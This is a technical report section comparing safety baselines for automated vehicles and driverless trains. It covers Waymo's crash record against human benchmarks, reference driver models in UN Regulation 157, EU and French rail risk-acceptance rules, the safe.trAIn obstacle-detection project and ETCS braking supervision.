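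Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the shadow system had been in control. If the shadow system would brake at 3 m/s² and the driver holds speed, then after three seconds the real car is 13.5 metres ahead of where the system would have put it. From then on, the system's inputs come from a situation it would not have been in. *CriticalScenes* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests that compare an AI's planned path with recorded driving, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that such tests miss errors that compound. A team can reduce the problem by starting a simulation from the logged moment of disagreement, with traffic that reacts to the car, and running it once with each system in control.

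## Evidence from cars: road records and reference drivers

Cars offer richer baselines than trains or spacecraft because there are many of them, they come into conflict with other road users every day, and police and researchers have recorded human driving for decades. In the US cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in nearly four injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so within months it can record enough crashes for a comparison. No simulated demonstrator, including SAFEXPLAIN's, can produce such a record.

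Researchers use human driving as a baseline in two ways. They can compare the crash rate of an automated fleet with that of human drivers on similar roads. They can also write a mathematical model of a good driver, called a reference driver, and run it through the same simulated situations as the automated system. Road records measure real harm, but they take a long time to collect and combine crashes with many different causes. Researchers can assess a single manoeuvre quickly with a reference driver, but the result depends on how good the model is.

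### Waymo's record on surface streets

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
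| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with an expected 1,023 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the counts are 3 and 58. Although three is a small number, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes over this distance, Waymo's rate would be 85% below the human benchmark.

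The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. False interventions can cause front-to-rear crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total includes any caused this way.

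### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Comparing the raw crash reports would be unfair to Waymo. Until June 2025, US federal rules required operators of automated cars to report any physical contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes with injuries. Waymo therefore limits the main comparison to more serious outcomes. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state estimates of distance driven for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.

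The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated the second way, so the benchmark has to be too. In 2022, the United States as a whole had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's reductions against the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, which are not corrected this way, are at least as large, so the overall conclusion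 does not depend on the correction.

The last adjustment is for location. Human crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. The adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one. Because crash rates vary so much by location, a national average would also be a poor baseline.

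The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), summarises two of them. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A second paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at around 80% while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so the early result is unlikely to have been luck.

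### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's record with a different method. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. They left out the automated cars' crashes that a human would probably not have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

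The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a human driving or were not crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Including uncertain cases, 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

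Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate on the same kinds of road was 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, so that difference could be due to chance. These figures show no sign that needless braking makes Waymo's cars more likely to be hit from behind.

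The two studies agree about the direction of the result but use very different benchmarks for injury crashes:

| City | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues | Human rate, Waymo | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference between the two human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues' after accounting for that correction. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's choice seems to match its service better, but the most impressive city result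 depends heavily on this weighting. A reduction of roughly three quarters is easier to defend across both methods than one of 90%.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Human averages include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make an automated car "safe", because the average reflects how people drive and not how well they could. Waymo answers that the average is the right baseline for measuring the effect on the status quo. Both positions are reasonable, but a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober, attentive driver gains less than the 82% improvement over the average.

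Narrower human baselines are hard to build, because nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover. Some partial substitutes exist:

- **Drivers of newer cars.** Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models. Better vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.
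- **Ride-hail drivers.** *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as baselines, and found that automated cars with a safety driver on board had a similar crash rate to human drivers. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot there, so the comparison was much less precise for cars without a safety driver.

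Robotaxis also often travel empty. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. Having fewer people to injure inflates the reduction in injury crashes, but it can't be the main reason for that reduction. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The comparison misses some harm because it covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi stops in an awkward place and two other drivers collide while avoiding it, Waymo's total does not include the crash. The human benchmark also does not count such a crash against the stopped vehicle. The data are also of little use for comparing deaths. At the human rate in the data of Teoh and colleagues, 271.3 million miles on surface streets would produce about six fatal crashes, too few for a reliable comparison, and Waymo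 does not report deaths separately.

No other operator has published enough data for a similar comparison. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because only Waymo released its mileage in a usable form. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

Waymo's record also reflects the whole service, including the car's sensors, neural networks, monitors and fallbacks, the choice of streets, and the remote staff who can give the car extra information in unusual situations. Nobody has run the same fleet without its monitors or with a different safety rule. The 82% reduction therefore doesn't show how much any component contributes, and it provides no evidence on whether a graduated rule would do better than a binary one.

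### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from freeways and citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

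Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

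The ban is consistent with the crash record, which covers only surface streets and so provides no evidence about freeways. The record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that drive past road workers without hitting anyone. Even if the benchmark had included freeways, the average would hardly have changed. If Waymo's cars had made 15 incursions and every one had ended in an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen from 182 to 197, and its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

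An average hides such a failure because the situation that triggers it is rare. But the risk to workers inside the closure depends on how often a car enters once it reaches the barrier. A useful test would therefore measure incursions per closure encountered and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers at the same closures.

Automated cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake, as three apparently did at a row of cones near Burlingame. If a human driver misread the cones, the next driver would probably read them correctly. A software defect can persist across the fleet until an update removes it, and an update can introduce a new one. Waymo's published figures pool all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each version.

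Before Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways, the company must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requires demonstrative evidence about particular situations, which the comparative record cannot supply. The DMV left Waymo's permission for surface streets in place. Its response was graduated in the organisational sense, because it decided separately for each type of road.

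### Reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

A regulator that must approve a car before it goes on sale cannot wait for a road record. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes four options. The regulator can set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, and leave the manufacturer to prove that the car meets it. It can set a target for a fixed set of scenarios, weighted by how often they occur. It can define the situations in which the car must not crash. Or it can prescribe how the car must drive.

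UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. The first version limited them to 60 km/h and did not allow lane changes. The regulation mostly defines situations that a system must handle, so manufacturers know what to design for and authorities can test it. But as Mattas and colleagues acknowledge, passing gives little indication of how many accidents the system will prevent compared with a human driver.

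The riskiest situation for such a system is probably a cut-in, when a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Nobody could avoid a crash with a car that swerves in two metres away, so the regulation needs a line between preventable and unpreventable cut-ins. For a slower vehicle whose sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the line is:

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed v. The first term on the right is the time to collision a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds for it to react. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the gap is larger, the automated car must avoid the crash.

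The regulation also contains two models of a "competent and careful" human driver, both of which can brake but not steer. A tester simulates a cut-in with one of the models driving. If the model avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a cut-in | The other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The predicted paths of the two cars could conflict |
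| Condition for braking | A fixed delay of 1.15 s has passed and the TTC is below 2 s | The estimated risk is above zero |
| Strength of braking | 7.6 m/s², which it reaches after 0.6 s | 0 to 4 m/s² in proportion to the risk, and up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |

The threshold model either carries on or brakes hard, like a binary rule. The Fuzzy Safety Model is closer to a graduated rule because it uses fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no condition with a value between 0 and 1. One value measures whether the car is still driving defensively. If this value is 0.25 and no crash is imminent, the model brakes at a quarter of its comfortable maximum, or 1 m/s². A second value measures whether a crash is imminent and permits harder braking.

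### Everyday driving on the highD recordings

Mattas and colleagues compared four models with human drivers in highD, a dataset of vehicle paths recorded from drones above German motorways. The models were the threshold model, the fuzzy model, a simulation of the regulation's cut-in formula, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye.

They concluded that the regulation's existing requirements sometimes ignore what good drivers do to prevent an emergency. A driver who sees a car drifting towards the lane often eases off early and so never has to brake hard. The fuzzy model reproduced this behaviour, braking mildly early on to avoid harsh braking later.

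Mattas and colleagues developed the fuzzy model themselves, so an independent test would be useful. The highD data they used record everyday traffic, which makes them a limited guide to emergencies but good for finding false interventions. In many cases, the fuzzy model braked unnecessarily for a car in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking.

### The same models in 38 near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on real emergencies from a US study that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. From 685 dangerous cut-ins and merges in the study's records, they and an earlier team selected 38 near-crashes in which an undistracted driver had braked in time.

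For each event, the researchers reconstructed both cars' paths from the video. They removed the human driver's reaction by holding that driver's car at a constant speed from the moment braking began, and let one of the models take over. The other car always followed its recorded path. With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
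| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of events in which it braked later than the human | 79% | 26% |
| Braked before the other car left its lane (human drivers: 63%) | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The threshold model has a fixed delay and ignores sideways speed, so it reacts no faster to a violent swerve than to a slow drift. Olleja and colleagues conclude that it does not represent a competent and careful driver. Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, so they were not an elite group, and a model of a careful driver should probably have braked earlier than they did.

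The fuzzy model had the opposite problem. In five events, it braked more than two seconds before the human. In one, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect that small sideways movements triggered the braking well before the other driver began to change lanes.

Both timing differences are far larger than chance would explain, but the evidence on crashes is much weaker. The two models ran the same events, and their crash results differ in only three of them, all in favour of the fuzzy model. The McNemar test from the worked example gives p = 0.25 for a three-to-zero split, so the crash counts alone do not show that the fuzzy model is safer.

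This test also could not measure false interventions properly, because every event began with a real conflict. The closest to harmless were 14 events in which the cars would have missed each other without any reaction. The threshold model did not brake in four of these. The fuzzy model braked in all 14, but so did the human drivers, so its response may have been sensible.

Errors in either direction matter for approval. If the reference driver reacts too slowly, it crashes where a good human driver would not, and the regulation allows an automated car to crash there too. If it is too cautious, it can make a crash look preventable when no human could have prevented it. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, steadies, and two seconds later swerves across. The fuzzy model might avoid the crash because it had already slowed down in response to the drift, although a careful driver would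 have had no reason to brake.

### Why this is not a test of graduation

The two models in the near-crash tests differ in how they detect a cut-in as well as in how hard they brake. The threshold model responds to the other car's position in its lane, whereas the fuzzy model predicts where both cars are going. Detecting a cut-in more than a second earlier is a large advantage, however the car brakes afterwards. The graduated rule had fewer crashes and showed less restraint than the binary one, but graduated braking alone may not explain those results.

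The same path prediction also made the fuzzy model too sensitive, because it treated small movements as the start of a conflict. A binary rule with the same prediction and no minimum risk level would react to those movements too, but with full braking, so the graduated response would be less disruptive.

A researcher could separate the two effects by building the two missing combinations, path prediction with full braking and the position threshold with proportional braking, and running all four versions on the same 38 events. All four would need the same maximum deceleration, since the threshold model can brake at 7.6 m/s² and the fuzzy model only at 6 m/s².

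### How scenario parameters can change the result

The assessment of a reference driver also depends on which cut-ins the tester simulates. In an invented example, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide. The rear car is closing at 10 m/s and is 15 metres behind the other car when that car touches the lane marking. Once the threshold model starts to brake, it needs about 9.5 metres to match the other car's speed.

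If the other car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it takes 0.95 seconds to get from the 0.375-metre threshold to the marking. By then, most of the model's 1.15-second delay has passed, and braking starts with a gap of 13 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision. At 1.5 m/s, the car reaches the marking in only 0.32 seconds, so braking starts with a gap of 6.7 metres and the cars collide at a relative speed of about 6.5 m/s.

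The model avoids the crash when the other car cuts in at a sideways speed of up to about 0.8 m/s. If 90% of a tester's simulated cut-ins are slower than that, the model crashes in 10% of them. If another tester runs a set in which half are faster, the same model crashes in 50%, though neither tester has made a mistake. A crash rate from simulation therefore means little without the distribution of the parameters used.

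Small differences in how researchers describe a model can matter just as much. Olleja and colleagues give the threshold model's perception step as a time of 0.4 seconds, while Mattas and colleagues give it as a sideways distance of 0.72 metres. The two are equivalent when the other car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, but not at lower speeds:

| Sideways speed | Gap at start of braking, with 0.4 s for perception | Gap at start of braking, with 0.72 m for perception |
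|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 13.0 m (enough) | 2.6 m (too late) |
| 1.5 m/s | 6.7 m (too late) | 5.9 m (too late) |

With the distance version, the slow cut-in becomes unpreventable, and an automated car that failed to stay behind would have an excuse.

Scenarios taken from real traffic have more realistic parameters, but researchers still have to choose which events to include. The US study found its near-crashes mainly by searching for hard braking and swerving, so its records rarely include drivers who noticed a cut-in early and slowed down gently, although a "competent and careful" model may need to copy exactly those drivers. The 38 selected events also exclude drivers who steered away instead of braking. Different selection criteria could have changed the human baseline, and therefore the measured delay of both models.

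## Evidence from trains: accepted reference systems and obstacle detection

European rail law has a procedure for comparing a new system with an existing one, so a railway, unlike Waymo, does not have to design its own baseline. But a suitable existing system is hard to find, because on open lines drivers have always been responsible for spotting people and fallen trees on the track, and few researchers have measured how well they do it.

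### Three ways to accept a risk

The procedure belongs to the Common Safety Method, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out. A company that makes a significant change to the railway must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable in at least one of three ways:

1. It follows a code of practice, meaning written rules that the rail sector widely recognises and that control the hazard.
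2. It compares the new system with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use.
3. It estimates the risk explicitly and compares the result with an acceptance criterion.

The company chooses among the three. An independent assessor checks the work but may not impose a different method.

The first route is unavailable for AI obstacle detection because the railway software standard EN 50716 advises against AI in safety functions. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) notes that developers could still deviate from the standard. No ready-made package of measures exists, so they would have to justify the deviation for their particular application and prove that their own measures are effective enough for the required integrity level.

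For the second route, the reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. If the new system deviates from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two routes.

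For the third route, the European Commission gives design targets for technical failures. If a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, a company need not reduce the risk further as long as the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. If a failure could kill someone but would typically affect very few people, the limit is once in ten million hours. The company must also control systematic faults, such as design errors.

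### The French rule: at least as safe overall

France has a similar principle for metros, trams and some secondary railways, called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent"). A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one or as comparable systems elsewhere. *Décret n° 2017-439* (2017) contains much the same requirement for local freight lines.

The word "overall" leaves room for trade-offs, but STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for guided transport, limits them. An operator must not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. It also must not count the lives a new tram line saves by getting people out of their cars, because every new line could then be less safe than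 the last. The comparison must also account for advances in good practice, so matching a thirty-year-old system may not be enough.

These limits address a weakness of the averages used in the car evidence, where a large reduction in ordinary crashes can hide a new kind of failure. France now also applies GAME to automated road transport, and STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how.

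The 2022 guide accepts the same three kinds of proof as the EU regulation. It requires an explicit risk analysis for innovations, which usually have no reference system. It also warns that numbers alone are not suitable proof of safety for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact.

### Can a human driver be the reference system?

Driverless metros have run for years, but they are a poor reference system for a regional train because barriers and tunnels keep most obstacles off their tracks. Röhrig knows of no system that fully takes over obstacle detection from the driver on an open line.

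Tagiew and Balaji, of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) that the driver can be the reference system. A computer does not have to copy everything a driver does, because the regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces. Experts generally accept that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a camera-based detector would need a fairly simple comparison with drivers for each function.

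Showing that a train with lidar is at least as safe as a driver would require another reference system or an explicit risk estimate, because a lidar is not similar to an eye. Lidar can therefore make the legal argument harder, even though it probably makes the train safer.

The comparison also depends on how narrowly the function is defined. *Beyond object identification* (2024) distinguishes detecting that something is there from recognising what it is (a person) and identifying it in detail (a worker in a safety vest). A driver may react differently to a track worker who has seen the train than to a child playing near the rails. A test of detection alone would not measure the driver's judgement in such cases.

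### How far train drivers can see

Tagiew and Balaji collected earlier measurements of the distance at which drivers notice objects. The last column of the table below adds the highest speed from which a train braking at 1 m/s² could stop within that distance, ignoring the driver's reaction time.

| Object | Distance at detection | Source of the measurement | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|
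| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m (median) | German field tests | 102 km/h |
| Passenger car | 300 m (median) | German field tests | 88 km/h |
| Person without a safety jacket | 240 m (median) | German field tests | 79 km/h |
| Person or car at night | Under 60 m (median) | German field tests | Under 39 km/h |
| Child-sized target | 186 m (mean) | Russian field tests | 69 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m (median) | Japanese accident records | 39 km/h |
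| Fallen rock | 30 m (median) | Japanese accident records | 28 km/h |

The field tests probably overstate how far away drivers spot obstacles, because the drivers knew they were in an experiment. The accident records understate it, because they omit drivers who saw a tree early and stopped. The true distances in ordinary service may lie in between.

A train driver at normal speed often cannot stop in time. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in one European region from January 2022 to January 2024, which found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions. A driverless train could match this record and still hit most of the people and objects in its path. That might satisfy the regulation, but passengers and the public may expect a machine to do better.

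Tagiew and Balaji also published a dataset of 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The simulated trains ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The dataset includes each driver's reaction time and distance from the cube. Developers could compare these with a detector's results in the same scenes.

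These drivers were unusually well prepared. They knew what to look for, and on one route they met eight cubes in under half an hour, while a real driver may go months without meeting an obstacle. The dataset also leaves out how many cubes the drivers missed, which is the number an approval authority needs most because it would set a detector's limit as a miss rate.

### safe.trAIn: a target of 1%

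The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for a driverless regional train on an open line. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with 16 partners, led by Siemens. The train was to run at grade of automation 4, with no staff on board. Its perception system had to detect people on the track and obstacles heavy enough to endanger the passengers, such as trees, rocks and cars.

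In the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, the Siemens engineer Marc Zeller (2025) gives the safety target as "overall as good as driver". The project translated this into a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss one in every hundred obstacles it encounters, which is a recall of 99%. Zeller proposes measuring recall over a set of scenarios and against the definition of the safety function. This matters because a train may capture hundreds of images of the same person, and missing some of the early ones is harmless if the system still detects the person in time to brake.

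The 1% figure comes from an earlier German project, ATO-Risk, and further analysis. Tagiew and Balaji report that ATO-Risk derived its human error rates from human reliability analysis, a theoretical method that experts consider less realistic than simulator studies or accident records. The baseline for the AI is therefore partly a theoretical estimate of driver performance.

To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a team would need 299 independent encounters with no misses. That is feasible in simulation, but the team would need a sample of that size for each condition the claim covers, such as night or heavy rain. It would also have to report the false alarm rate.

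The same detector can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on which of the three routes a company takes. Suppose a train encounters a person or large obstacle once every 10,000 operating hours. A detector that misses 1% of them would miss one every million hours. If each miss counts as a technical failure that could kill someone, this is ten times the limit of one in ten million hours. The detector would then fail to meet the design target under explicit risk estimation, but it could pass a comparison with drivers.

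### The architecture and its virtual test field

The safe.trAIn architecture uses lidar and cameras, with several AI detectors and one object detector that does not use AI. A fusion component combines their results and accounts for the uncertainty of each. A separate network finds the track in the camera images, because a person beside the line and a person between the rails require different responses. Satellite positioning and a map locate the train, and monitors check the components as they run.

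Such redundancy depends on the detectors failing at different times. If two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 0.25% of the time. But if fog blinds both in 1% of encounters, fog alone uses up the whole 1% allowance. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023), which follows the explicit estimation route for driverless freight trains, also assumes that redundant channels fail independently. A team that makes this assumption should measure how often its detectors fail together.

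*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, explains that real test runs on a working railway are difficult and expensive. The project therefore planned its tests for a virtual test field, which places the perception software in simulated scenarios. The SAFEXPLAIN rail demonstrator could do the same with its simulated inputs. The partners started with people on the track in ideal conditions and added large obstacles in the second half of the project. They aimed to show how a safety proof could work, not to produce a complete one.

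### AI metrics and the safety argument

The partners organised the safety argument around 22 AI safety concerns, such as *inaccurate data labels*. These concerns are properties of AI that could make a system unsafe and that conventional methods do not cover. Engineers break a concern down into goals for the particular use, turn the goals into requirements they can check, and apply metrics or countermeasures to produce evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this method to the track detector, whose network marks which parts of a camera image belong to the track. For inaccurate labels, a requirement might limit the share of wrongly labelled track in a sample that a second person has checked.

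Choosing that limit is the weak point of the method. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) acknowledge in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that it is often unclear how a single concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to set the thresholds by judgement.

Some of the project's metrics test whether a network gives the right answer for the right reason. One measures how much a network responds to a concept that people understand. For the "obstacle" class, the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" got identical scores, which Zeller takes as a sign that the network responds to a context common to both. If that context is the rails, the network has a similar problem to the network that recognised bears by the snow, and an ordinary accuracy figure would not have revealed it.

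Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes PROWL, a monitor that looks for objects outside the operational design domain. It stores typical image features for each known kind of object and flags anything that doesn't match. In one example, it correctly flagged a shopping cart, which it hadn't been trained to recognise. But it can also flag a known object whose main features are hidden, such as a person in an unusual pose. Flagging a person on the track may be the right result, but elsewhere such flags could cause false interventions.

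Zeller and Schnitzer identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns and consider one irrelevant, because people and trees will not change much during a train's service life. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

- **Synthetic data.** No one has adequately shown that results from artificial images carry over to real ones.
- **Corner cases.** The team would need a way to find the rare situations in the operational design domain and a reliable monitor for unfamiliar ones.
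- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to show that the network's different kinds of uncertainty are under control.
- **Data drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed since training, but the project did not apply them.

The gap in synthetic data is the most damaging, because the project relied on a virtual test field.

### What the assessors found

Three of Germany's large testing organisations took part in the project, and two of their assessments are quite critical. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* concludes that the system did not meet its functional requirements, especially the 600-metre detection range, and that the evidence was less mature than for conventional software. The approach seemed suitable in principle, but the partners needed to apply it more thoroughly, above all in proving that their safety measures were as effective as claimed.

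TÜV NORD also notes that the project did not examine the tools used for training. Because these tools, rather than a programmer, produce a network's behaviour, a fault in one can change that behaviour and is harder to find than in conventional development. Röhrig adds that a lack of test data delayed the project, and TÜV Rheinland could start its trial assessment only near the end.

The system missed the 600-metre requirement but may still have performed at least as well as a driver. Drivers in the German field tests noticed a person without a safety jacket at 240 metres, so a detector with a range of 400 metres would outperform them and still fail the requirement. TÜV NORD's summary does not give the range the system achieved.

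The main published numbers from safe.trAIn, 1% missed obstacles and 600 metres, are therefore targets. Zeller's talk includes no measured miss rate, false alarm rate or comparison with drivers in the same scenes. The project is still useful because it worked out what a safety case for such a train would need. Its assessors also listed the gaps, which makes it more informative than a demonstration that reports only success.

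### A safety shield for reading signals

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train* (2024) reports measured results from simulations in which an AI reads trackside signals. The researchers tested the AI with and without a safety shield, which stores the signals' locations and stops the train if the AI finds no signal at one of them. They also varied a certificate checker, which can reject the AI's detections.

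| | Share of safe runs in the three configurations |
|---|---|
| Without the safety shield | 100%, 100% and 63.2% |
| With the safety shield | 82.8%, 80.4% and 63.0% |

The shield appears to make the train less safe, probably because the train travelled further with it and had more opportunities to make a dangerous mistake. The AI often detected stop signals that did not exist. With neither safeguard, the train always halted at the first of these and never got far enough to read a real signal correctly. The researchers measured the distance travelled to catch such cases.

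The certificate checker can also cause the train to pass a real stop signal if it wrongly rejects the AI's detection. This probably explains why one configuration in each row was safe in only 63% of runs. The researchers also tried exempting stop signals from the check, so that the checker could not overrule a correct decision to stop.

None of these configurations is nearly as safe as a conventional signalling system. The study is still useful because it reports movement as well as safety.

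Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and other partners have run a driverless train on an open network to move it into and out of service. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, staff in a control centre decide whether the train restarts after automatic braking, because they can currently assess the situation faster and more reliably than the technical system.

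### ETCS braking supervision: gradual warnings, a binary brake

Trains already have a graduated safety rule that engineers can verify. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and makes sure the train stops before the end of the track it has permission to use. ETCS does not detect obstacles. Trackside equipment sends it the point where the train must stop, and the on-board computer calculates the train's braking distance several times a second.

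ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the European Union Agency for Railways, describes five limits that the train can cross as it approaches the stopping point:

1. **Indication.** The display invites the driver to start braking.
2. **Permitted speed.** The train is now too fast, and the display makes this more visible.
3. **Warning.** The driver hears an additional alarm.
4. **Service brake intervention.** The computer applies the normal brakes fully. This step is optional, and railways use it to avoid emergency braking, which can damage trains and track.
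5. **Emergency brake intervention.** The computer overrides the driver and applies the emergency brake.

ERA gives the example of a three-coach passenger train at 160 km/h on a slight downhill slope, without the optional service brake step. If the driver does nothing and the speed stays constant, the approach looks like this:

| Distance to the stopping point | Time since the indication | Response |
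|---|---|---|
| 2,107 m | 0 s | Indication |
| 1,707 m | 9 s | Overspeed display |
| Between 1,707 m and 1,529 m | Between 9 s and 13 s | Audible warning |
| 1,529 m | 13 s | Emergency brake |

If the driver brakes after the indication, the limits move closer to the stopping point as the train slows, and the later steps may never happen.

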